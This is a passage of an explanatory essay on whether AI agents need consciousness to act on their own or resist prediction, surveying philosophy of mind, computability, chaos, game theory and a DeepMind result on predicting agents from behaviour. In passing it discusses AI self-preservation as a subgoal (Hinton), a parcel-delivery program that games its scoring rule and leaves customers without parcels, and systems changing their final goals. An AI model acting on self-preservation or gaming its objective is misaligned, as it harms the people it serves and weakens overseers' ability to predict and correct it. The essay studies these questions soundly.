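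Searle did not suggest that Deep Blue's moves were weaker as a result. He accepted that only behaviour matters for many purposes, such as flying aircraft and driving cars. He also thought it easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots that kill every human they recognise. Someone who agreed with him about Deep Blue would have no reason to predict its next move differently, so his conclusion is about how to describe the machine.

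Yet Searle also inferred that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. This prediction requires the further premise that a machine without real motives will not do what one with real motives would. His own chess example counts against this premise. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard who will be crushed if Deep Blue wins. That person would care which outcomes Deep Blue brings about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player". Similarly, people can predict how bears will behave without settling whether bears are conscious.

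In Searle's defence, he was writing about a machine with malicious motives, and if malice requires consciousness, an unconscious machine cannot be malicious. But Bostrom's warning did not depend on malice. He called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal" about consciousness and considered it irrelevant to his book whether a machine's thoughts could really be about anything.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle as writing that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard objects that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour. The objection is a little unfair, since Searle was discussing the project of building an artificial brain, and behaviour alone would not show that it had reproduced a mind. But Hibbard is right that a self-driving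 car can injure someone without malice, which is why its makers work on safety.

The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining "intelligence" only in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A contributor to the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) quotes his conclusion that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

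MIRI concedes that we understand consciousness too poorly to rule out that a machine would need it to plan, or to understand other minds, as well as people do. If a machine does need it, someone who knew that a machine was unconscious could confidently predict that it would not make certain kinds of plan. But this hypothesis about how minds work would need evidence, and Searle's argument provides none, because he allows that designers can make computers behave as if they had a psychology.

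### Agency without experience

List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. In his view, consciousness is a first-person matter, since a conscious being has experiences from its own point of view, while free will is a third-person matter, since observers can in principle establish from outside whether a system meets his three conditions for it. He gives two imaginary cases. A philosophical zombie is physically just like a person and behaves identically, but has no experiences. It would still have free will, because it would act for goals. An "experience machine" might have experiences passively, as if watching a film it could not stop, but it would lack free will because it would choose nothing.

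Many philosophers consider zombies logically possible, but Dennett thought the idea incoherent. Zombies are poor evidence about real machines because they behave like people without being conscious only by definition. Someone who thinks consciousness helps people plan can reply that removing it from a real person would change what the person does. A chess computer is better evidence because it exists and beats people at chess, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

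List does not claim to have refuted Searle. He acknowledges that free will would require consciousness if acting on beliefs and desires were shown to require it, as some philosophers think it does. But he prefers "thin" definitions, which assume as little as possible, so he leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency, while Searle includes it. Switching between the two definitions would not change any prediction about the parcel program.

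### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made originality the mark of a mind. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they complained that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encourages programmers to use tricks. They proposed a test that depends on whether the machine's designer can account for what it produces. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out what it takes to pass:

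- The machine produces some output, such as a story or an idea.
- The output results from processes that the machine can repeat, and is not a fluke caused by faulty hardware.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

To argue from this that machines cannot act on their own, we have to add that acting on one's own requires originating something, and that designers can always explain what their machines produce. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), a website sceptical of machine minds, Bringsjord added a further requirement, calling consciousness "part of the equation" for deep creativity.

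A program passes the Lovelace Test only if its programmer cannot explain the result afterwards, so surprising the designer is not enough. In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, Marks admits that the answers computer programs give sometimes surprise him, but insists that they always result from the programming. The parcel program would fail the test. Its designers would not have predicted what it did, but they would understand it within minutes by watching a recording and checking the scoring rule.

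Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could pass the test, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine learns, its designer could work out what data it must have learned from. If this is right, the test cannot distinguish predictable machines from unpredictable ones. An explanation that takes years to work out also doesn't help someone who has to deal with the machine sooner.

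Whether a machine passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to say that training strengthened whatever earned a reward, designers can explain everything a trained network does. If they must say why it produced a particular output rather than another, they often cannot do so for a large neural network, and some of its outputs might pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing as wanting to allow for a machine that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. But a machine that passed by this stricter standard might fail a year later without having changed, because engineers had developed better tools for studying it. Passing would therefore depend on what engineers know, and would be weak evidence that the machine was conscious.

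Riedl's version of the test drops the requirement that nobody can explain the output. A judge asks for a particular kind of work that meets certain conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge adds conditions until the machine fails, and its score is the average number of rounds it passes with different judges. The test measures what a machine can do, and a judge need not know whether it is conscious.

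### Integrated information theory

List names the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues among the researchers who connect free will with consciousness. Their paper *Only what exists can cause* (2022) applies integrated information theory, a much-disputed theory of consciousness that Tononi developed. On this theory, a thing exists in its own right only if its present state makes a difference to its own past and future states. This intrinsic causal power must belong to the thing as a whole, not just to its parts. Tononi and colleagues identify consciousness with a maximum of this integrated power. They argue that only what exists in its own right can truly cause anything, so only a conscious being truly chooses.

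Two switches can illustrate what "integrated" means. At each tick of a clock, each switch moves to the position the other has just had. If the left switch is up and the right one is down, at the next tick the left will certainly be down and the right up. Replacing the signals between them with coin tosses lowers the probability of that outcome from 1 to ¼, so the connection between the switches makes a difference. If each switch kept its own position instead, there would be no signals to replace and nothing would change. The theory treats the connected pair as a single system and the unconnected pair as two separate ones. Its actual measure, Φ (phi), is more complicated and is based on the division of the system that makes the least difference.

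According to the theory, whether a system chooses anything depends on its physical circuit, not on the program running on it. An ordinary computer's circuits have very little integration as a whole, so the computer chooses nothing, even if its program imitates a person perfectly. Supporters could accept that the parcel program repeats its drop-offs, but they would say that the program decides nothing and that small parts of the hardware are the only causes.

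This conclusion does not help anyone predict an agent's behaviour. Take a circuit in which signals loop back and affect its later states. For any fixed number of steps, an engineer can build a second circuit without loops that responds to every input in the same way, by using a fresh copy of the parts for each step. Integrated information theory gives a circuit without loops a Φ of zero. Two players could therefore make identical moves throughout a ten-minute round, though one had some integrated causal power and the other had none. If the theory is true, only the first is really choosing, but an opponent would find them equally hard to predict.

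### Goals and living bodies

Enactivists think that perception, reasoning and language are rooted in the way living things keep themselves alive. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* uses this view to argue that language models do not want anything. It begins with the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a cell as a network of processes that produces its own components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that a cell has to let in matter and energy to go on producing itself, but has to keep things out to remain distinct. It must therefore regulate what passes through its membrane according to its needs. Some things are good for it and others bad, and in the enactivist view this is where goals come from.

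Enactivists argue that a system has goals of its own only if some outcomes matter to it, and that outcomes matter only to a system that has to act to stay in existence. Nothing a language model writes helps to maintain the model or causes it to fall apart, so they conclude that it has no goals of its own. In a related argument, which List mentions, the biologist Keith Farnsworth holds that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts exist by means of one another.

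This is an argument about selfhood more than consciousness, since a single cell counts as a rudimentary agent. Di Paolo also thinks people could conceivably build a machine with goals of its own. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them, but may overheat when it does. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a robot would be harder to predict than an ordinary one, because its user would have to know its temperature and energy as well as its instructions. Enactivism therefore gives some support to the contribution claim, that self-awareness or something like it makes an agent less predictable.

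It is less clear that a machine without a self-maintaining body will be predictable or harmless. The Quanta Magazine essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The essay replies that self-preservation has to be the core goal and cannot be a subgoal. This may be a good account of what it is to care about surviving, but it does not answer Hinton's prediction. Suppose that the parcel game ends as soon as the van runs out of fuel. Rounds in which the program refuels will score higher, so training will teach it to refuel. An enactivist can accept that the program will refuel and still deny that fuel or points matter to it, since a round with no points does it no harm.

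Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a better objection to Hinton in the same essay. She argues that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't try to acquire all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them, so she doubts that intelligent systems will generally pursue such subgoals. Experiments can test this claim because it is about behaviour. But she doesn't think a machine must have real desires to be dangerous. She warns that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

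### Saba's argument about plans

Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, argues that language models are harmless on their own. Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, sets aside the damage that hurricanes do and the harm that people do by misusing knives. He is concerned with the danger from an intelligent system that decides to cause harm, and he argues as follows:

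1. To cause harm, the system has to devise a plan.
2. The plan consists of a series of subgoals.
3. Before moving on to the next subgoal, the system has to know that it has achieved the last one.
4. To know this, it has to be able to tell what has become true as a result of its actions.
5. Language models cannot tell what is true, so they cannot cause harm.

Unlike Searle's argument, Saba's clearly gives us a reason to predict different behaviour. If Saba is right, a language model cannot complete a plan with several steps. That prediction would fail today. Even Quanta Magazine, which denies that current systems have any goals of their own, describes agents that "carry out multistep plans by acting on their digital environments".

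Saba overstates what a plan requires. Language models often fail to distinguish true statements from false ones, as he says, but a system can respond to the completion of a step without being a good judge of truth in general. A washing machine starts to wash when a sensor registers that the drum is full. Similarly, an agent that tries to save a file can respond to the confirmation or error message it receives. Saba calls language models "passive", and his argument is more persuasive for a model that never receives any results.

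Saba could reply that neither the washing machine nor the agent knows anything. He writes that the idea of knowing does not apply to a language model, because it only computes multiplications and additions. If so, his third step is false, because a system can move on to its next subgoal without knowledge in this demanding sense.

Some evidence also suggests that arithmetic can produce something like beliefs. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that training a model to predict text might lead it to form beliefs, since representing the world accurately helps with prediction. They consider whether models have beliefs to be largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably track locations in space and time. Saba adds that people are conscious of their own mental states and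 can reflect on them, but researchers can measure how accurately a model reports on itself without deciding whether it is conscious.

Saba's argument also does not cover unplanned harm. The parcel program leaves 19 customers without their parcels, though it has no plan to deprive them. He could class this with storm damage, but if the parcels contained medicine, the lack of a plan would not make the customers any better off.

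### Choosing one's own final goals

Some people say that machines don't act on their own because people always set them going. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should see what such machines do as collaboration between humans and robots, because humans initiate, supervise and manage it. List replies that a system waiting for instructions may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. A person would have launched the drone but not chosen its responses. Similarly, the designers of the parcel game start each round but did not choose the trick that wins it.

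Others use "autonomy" in a stronger sense, to mean choosing one's own final goals. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), by the philosopher Wolfram Totschnig, argues that a machine with general intelligence may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Many researchers have thought that a rational machine would never do this. If a program's only goal is to score points, giving up that goal would lead to fewer points, so by its own standard it should keep the goal. Totschnig argues that this reasoning depends on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values. Something similar to the change he describes can happen to people. A woman who has devoted her life to honouring a particular saint, and then discovers that he never existed, has to work out what she valued about him and what to do instead.

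If Totschnig is right, strong autonomy would make an agent harder to predict, because a forecaster who knows its final goal today could not assume that it will have the same goal in a year. But he bases his argument on the machine's understanding of the world, not on conscious experience, so it does not support the idea that strong autonomy requires consciousness. The Sharif University philosophers think consciousness is required, but even if they are right, a program can surprise people without strong autonomy. The parcel program will never evaluate whether points are worth having, yet its designers did not foresee how it would get them.

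## Mathematical results on deterministic systems that resist prediction

Mathematicians and philosophers have found at least six ways in which a forecaster can fail to predict a deterministic system, even though the system's past determines everything it will do. A radium atom, by contrast, is unpredictable because nothing in its past determines when it will decay. None of these six ways requires the system to have free will or awareness. In each case a particular forecaster fails, and another with different information or in a different position may succeed.

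| Kind of unpredictability | Why the forecast fails | Who could do better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing beforehand settles the outcome | Nobody, beyond giving the odds |
| Chaotic | Small errors of measurement grow quickly | Someone with finer measurements, for a while |
| Counterpredictive | The system reacts to the forecast | Anyone who keeps the forecast from the system |
| Uncomputable | No single method works for every program | Anyone who can run a program that has a time limit |
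| Cryptographic | The forecaster lacks a secret number | Anyone who has the number |
| Strategic | A player mixes moves so that no pattern helps an opponent | Anyone who sees the move before replying |
| Skill-based | A player finds moves that the forecaster would miss | An equally strong player, or anyone content to predict the result |

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, even though the rule is deterministic. A standard example is to take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Each step is simple arithmetic. Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.994 and about 0.022.

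Suppose a forecaster knows the starting value only to within 10⁻¹⁰. On average, the error doubles at each step. After 33 steps it reaches about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.86, which is most of the range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value to ten more decimal places reduces the initial error to 10⁻²⁰, but this extends the forecast by only about 33 steps, because 2³³ is roughly 10¹⁰.

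Trigonometry explains the doubling. If we write *x* as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, the next value is 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ), which equals sin²(2πθ). Each step therefore doubles θ, and we can drop the whole-number part of the result. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the first digit after the point. A forecaster who knows the first 33 binary digits of θ, or about ten decimal places, has none left after 33 steps, and the value then depends on digits that nobody measured.

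The system can still be predicted in some ways. A programmer who starts the same computer twice from exactly the same stored number will get the same sequence both times. The long-run pattern is also easy to predict. For almost any starting value, *x* is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and above 0.9 about 20 per cent of the time, so someone who cannot predict *x* at step 1,000 can still estimate the probability that it will be in either range.

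### A device that defies its forecaster

Even a forecaster with perfect measurements can fail if the system reacts to the forecast. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a counterpredictive device, a mechanism built to do the opposite of whatever prediction it is shown. The device is a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds in the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A beginner could write a program that does the same thing.

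Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the box's action, with 1 for green and 0 for red. The wiring makes *A* equal to 1 − *P*, but a correct prediction needs *A* to equal *P*. Both can be true only if *P* is ½, which is neither green nor red. Announcing odds instead of a colour does not help much. A designer could make the box flash red whenever the announced chance of green is 50 per cent or more, and green otherwise. The forecaster would then never give the actual outcome more than an even chance.

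This creates a puzzle about determinism. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that nothing in the future would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. In a deterministic world, such an intelligence should be able to predict the box, yet the box will falsify any prediction it is shown.

Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), argued that in some situations it is impossible in principle to predict what a person will do, however much the predictor knows or can calculate. In his version of the puzzle, nobody reveals the prediction. The person has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), noted that this argument would apply just as well to "a suitable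 robot". They objected that each side has to finish working out what the other will do, and the time each needs depends on how long the other spends calculating. Scriven had assumed that both could have enough time, but there may be no amount of time that is enough for both.

Ismael's version avoids this difficulty because the predictor has to give its answer to the box, so the box acts last however fast the predictor calculates. But the predictor can still be right every time if it keeps its real forecast to itself, for example by feeding "green" to the box and writing "red" on a slip of paper. An onlooker who knows what the predictor will announce can also forecast the box's behaviour correctly. The box's behaviour therefore still follows from earlier events, and the only forecast that must fail is one that the box receives.

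Ismael gives two reasons why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor. The first is that nobody inside the universe could know enough. A list of past events determines what happens next only if it is complete, because an omitted body could exert a force that changes the result. According to relativity, no influence travels faster than light, so some of what will affect tomorrow's events cannot have reached us yet. If a burst of radiation from a star four light years away is due to arrive tomorrow, no instrument on Earth can detect it today.

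This is a good reply to Laplace, but it hardly explains the box, because an engineer who knows which prediction someone will feed in can say which light will flash without knowing anything about distant stars. Ismael's second reason, which she calls interference, is more relevant here. Interference occurs when a prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, contrasts it with ignorance, as when an obstacle blocks our view, and with disturbance, as when we open a fridge to check whether its light is on. An obstacle hides a fact that is there whatever we believe about it, whereas with the box there is no settled answer for the predictor to find until it has decided what to announce.

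Ismael notes that interference is negligible for someone predicting the tides in New Zealand but common in social life. Published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and investors act on each other's predictions. Interference can also make a forecast come true. A bank may fail because its customers hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Interference also gives some support to the contribution claim, that self-awareness makes an agent harder to predict. The box reacts only to predictions in one format. A system that could read a newspaper article and had enough self-knowledge to recognise itself as the subject could change its plans and defy many more forecasts. But self-knowledge is not necessary for defying a forecast, since the box has little or none.

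### The halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input or run for ever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Write a new program, called D, that contains the checker. D takes the text of a program as its input and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
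2. If the checker reports that the program would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If the checker reports that it would run for ever, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If the checker reports that D will stop, D runs for ever. If the checker reports that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as an input, D does the opposite of the first program in the first column, the opposite of the second in the second column, and so on down the diagonal. D somewhat resembles Ismael's box with the forecaster built in. D receives its own text but processes it like any other text, so the proof does not depend on self-awareness.

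Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to almost anything else a program might do. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) summarises it as saying that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever print the word "delete". To find out whether some other program stops, we could write a new program that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "delete". The checker's answer for the new program would tell us whether the original program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do.

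These theorems rule out only a method that works for every program. We can tell without running it that a program that adds up ten numbers will stop. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who read too much into the theorems when they infer that we cannot always verify what a particular piece of code will do "unless we execute the code". Running a program does not always show whether it will stop either, because one that has been going for a year might stop tomorrow.

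### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the halting problem to decisions. He defines a decider as anything that takes in a question, processes it and either answers yes or no or keeps processing forever. Examples include a thermostat, a smartphone's operating system and a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. If a computer could in principle simulate how deciders work, then by Turing's argument no general method can predict what every decider will decide, or even whether it will reach a decision. Lloyd adds that a method that allows some mistakes can do better, and improved methods can bring the failure rate closer and closer to zero.

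Real deciders have limited time. If we count a failure to answer within a fixed number of steps as a no, we can predict every decision by running the decider for that many steps. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), a later paper on the same question, also notes that a program could predict all such time-limited deciders.

But Lloyd proves that the prediction cannot always be quick. Suppose every decider must answer within a time limit *T*, and imagine a table with a numbered row for each decider and a numbered column for each question. If some general method could fill in any entry within *T*, we could build a new decider that, given question *n*, looks up decider *n*'s answer to that question and gives the opposite. The new decider would also finish in time, so it would have its own row in the table. But on the question with the same number as its row, its answer would have to be the opposite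 of itself, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes. Lloyd cites a proof that time of the order of *T*² is enough for the diagonal entries, where the row and column numbers match, so a prediction about a decider limited to 1,000 steps might take something like a million.

Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computing as we do. His proof does not establish this, because it shows only that a general method must be slow in some cases. A forecaster may also know something useful about a particular decider. Lloyd himself used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. A forecaster with a faster computer could also finish before the decider,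 since the proof concerns the number of steps and not the time they take.

Lloyd uses his results to explain why people feel free, arguing that we cannot know what we will decide until we have gone through the decision process. He proposes a test with four questions. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? Anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. Lloyd thinks an operating system comes close to passing, because it has to allocate memory to itself and to other programs, while a thermostat is too simple. He stresses that passing does not require consciousness.

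Running a program in advance is harder when the program is an agent. To predict what an agent will do after searching the web tomorrow, a forecaster needs both a copy of the agent and tomorrow's search results. Running the copy on recorded or simulated results shows only what the agent would do if it received those results.

Stephen Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. Many of his examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Forecasters can sometimes avoid running the program by asking a less detailed question. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some cellular automata become predictable when we group the cells into blocks and ignore the small-scale detail.

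### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that turns a short secret number, called the seed, into a long sequence of bits (binary digits) that looks random. Cryptographers need generators whose output nobody can predict without the seed, and they state this requirement as the next-bit test. A forecaster sees as many bits of the sequence as they like, then guesses the next one. The generator passes if no efficient method guesses correctly with a probability noticeably greater than ½.

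The definition makes "efficient" and "noticeably" precise. If the seed has *n* bits, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Any such method must succeed with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*. An advantage of 1/2ⁿ is therefore allowed, but 1/*n*² is too large. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test also passes every other efficient test for telling its output from true randomness.

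A deterministic sequence can look irregular and still be predictable. One old type of random number generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant, divides by a third constant and keeps the remainder. Someone who knows the divisor can usually work out the other two constants from three successive numbers, and then predict all the rest. The digits of pi are also predictable if the forecaster knows where in pi the sequence starts, because the forecaster can calculate them.

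Trying every possible seed would take too long to break a good generator. A 256-bit seed can take about 10⁷⁷ values, so a computer that tested a billion billion seeds every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A faster method might exist, since nobody has proved that any generator passes the next-bit test. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Without one, cryptographers rely on generators that have resisted years of attempts to break them.

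As with Turing's Manchester program, the output is unpredictable only to outsiders, since anyone who has the generator and its seed can reproduce the whole sequence.

### Mixed strategies

Being unpredictable is an advantage in some situations. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. If the other player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher who notices can show heads every time and win 60 per cent of the rounds. The other player can hold the matcher to 50 per cent only by showing heads with probability ½, because the matcher can exploit a preference for either side.

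A player must show heads half the time overall, and each choice must be independent of the ones before it. If a player strictly alternates between heads and tails, an opponent who notices the pattern will win every round. The simplest way to make the choices independent is to toss the coin instead of choosing a side. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy.

An opponent who has read the player's entire program will still win only half the rounds, provided they cannot see the random numbers it is using. This is useful for a security patrol, since a burglar who learns that the guards choose their route at random still does not know where they will be tonight. Some animals also seem to vary their movements in ways that make them harder to catch.

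Depending on the stakes, the best strategy may be more predictable than tossing a fair coin. Suppose the matcher wins £2 when both coins show heads and £1 when both show tails, but loses £1 when they differ. The other player should show heads only 40 per cent of the time. The matcher then gains an average of 20p a round whether it shows heads (0.4 × £2 − 0.6 × £1) or tails (0.6 × £1 − 0.4 × £1). A forecaster who always guesses tails will be right 60 per cent of the time, but the matcher cannot use this to win more money.

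A computer can follow a mixed strategy with a pseudorandom generator and a few lines of code. It does not need to want to deceive anyone, and the programmer may have chosen the probability of each move.

### Stronger players

A strong chess player is unpredictable for a different reason. The moves surprise a weaker player because the weaker player would not have found them. They are not random, and the strong player may not care whether anyone foresees them.

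Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" is unlike the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator. Yudkowsky pointed out that a stronger player's actions may be hard to predict even though the outcome is easy to predict. For example, under the Elo system, widely used for chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91 per cent, of the available points. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can calculate this from the two ratings without being able to predict the moves.

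Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. Vinge himself went further, writing that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the world after the arrival of superhuman intelligence felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody could predict a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

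1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. They would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Even if every step is correct, the proof shows only that no person could predict all of the system's decisions. A much less intelligent person can still predict some of them. When a grandmaster has only one legal move, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it with certainty. A person who could predict 99 decisions out of 100, but not the hundredth, would not contradict the proof. Yampolskiy accepts that people may predict such systems better than chance, and describes his result as a general limit on how well they can do so.

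The third step is also doubtful, because a forecaster who has a copy of a system can predict it without matching its ability. A programmer who runs a second copy of a chess program on the same positions with the same random numbers can predict every move the program makes. The programmer could also play those moves, but hardly anyone would conclude that they were as good at chess as the program.

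Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the system. The rule works less well when the forecaster is the more intelligent of the two. A grandmaster can easily beat a beginner but may have little idea which blunder the beginner will make next. Yampolskiy also cites the observation that a program less capable than people may still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to consider.

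Forecasters can also rule out some outcomes. Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence Searle rejected, doubted Vinge's claim that we can't foresee what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives. He thought we could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences by assuming they are economically rational, for example. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures. No chemist, however clever, will turn lead into gold by mixing it with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

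This weakens Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A safety guarantee does not require predicting every action. If a chess program can only output legal moves, we know it will not delete anyone's files, even though we cannot predict how it will play. Such a guarantee is much harder to give for an agent that can do many different things, some of which nobody has thought of.

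Yampolskiy mentions consciousness only at the end of his paper. He speculates that the drive to become more intelligent might produce "superconsciousness" as a side effect, and that this might make a system even less predictable. He gives no argument for this, and his proof does not depend on it.

### What past behaviour tells us

In practice, people usually predict an agent by watching what it does and assuming that it will go on pursuing the same goals. Three researchers at Google DeepMind have worked out how far such predictions can reach when the agent's surroundings change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make four main assumptions:

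- The agent behaves as if it has a world model, an internal account of what causes what.
- It chooses whatever action its model implies will lead to the best results on average.
- Its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of its actions in the setting where observers have watched it. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The observers can see its circumstances, its actions and how well things turned out, and it has tried each action at least sometimes.

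Under these assumptions, the forecaster has the advantage of knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is competent. None of the assumptions involves consciousness. Bellot and colleagues use "belief" to mean a probability that follows from the world model, and make no claim about what happens inside the agent.

One example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. In the hospital where observers have watched the system, 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half. Among the 60 per cent at level 0, each treatment works for one patient in three. B is better overall, so the system will choose B.

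Now suppose the system moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Among the 40 per cent who would have been at that level anyway, B still works for all and A for half, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients. But nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60 per cent when their blood pressure is at level 1. The system's model might imply that B works for all of these patients and A for none, which would raise B's advantage to 80 points. Or it might imply the reverse, which would put B 40 points behind.

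Both models fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. Watching the system longer in the same hospital would not help, because they already know exactly how often each treatment works there.

The theorem states when observers can do better. In this example, they can be sure that the system will choose B only if B's known advantage is larger than the proportion of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. In symbols, where *z* is blood pressure at level 1:

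P(*z* and B works) − P(*z* and A works) > 1 − P(*z*)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the test fails. If 90 per cent of patients had already been at level 1 and B's known advantage were still 0.2, the right side would be 0.1. B would then be at least 10 points ahead, and the observers could rule out A. Past behaviour is a good guide when the new setting is mostly like the old one.

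Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something about its surroundings has changed, but the observers know nothing about how, they cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any action. More information about the new setting helps, as does watching the agent in several settings.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the medical system's beliefs may differ slightly from the true probabilities, B's possible advantage ranges from −55 to 88 points, rather than −40 to 80. The range also widens if the system pursues a goal that only resembles the one its designers intended. If the observers know nothing about how the two goals are related, they cannot rule anything out. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly concludes that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its world model without further tests.

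But an observer who cannot rule out an action may still have some idea what the agent will do. Doctors might know from other research that B is unlikely to stop working when a patient's blood pressure changes, and could reasonably bet on B. Engineers might also be able to examine the system's internal model directly. Bellot and colleagues show a limit on what can be inferred from behaviour alone, which is a reason to look for other evidence too.

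### How much the proofs tell us about a particular agent

These results show that certain kinds of unpredictability are possible, but none of them measures how unpredictable a given agent is. The halting problem applies to any general-purpose computer with enough memory, including one that a company uses only to calculate wages, yet a payroll clerk can still predict what that computer will print. Similarly, an AI agent might contain a chaotic process that never affects its decisions, or play chess brilliantly but book flights in a completely routine way.

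To measure how predictable an agent is, someone has to record forecasts and compare them with what it does. Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund in 900 cases out of 1,000, and a forecaster who studies it is right in 970. The forecaster makes 30 errors, 70 fewer than someone who always predicts a refund. Those 30 errors might be due to chance, a hidden seed, missing information about the customers or the forecaster's own mistakes, and we can't use a theorem to determine which.

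## Studies of animals and people

Biologists and psychologists have tried for decades to predict what animals and people will do. If unpredictable behaviour required free will or self-awareness, creatures with little of either should be easy to predict. The contribution claim, that awareness makes an agent harder to predict, implies only that people will tend to be harder to predict than flies, all else being equal.

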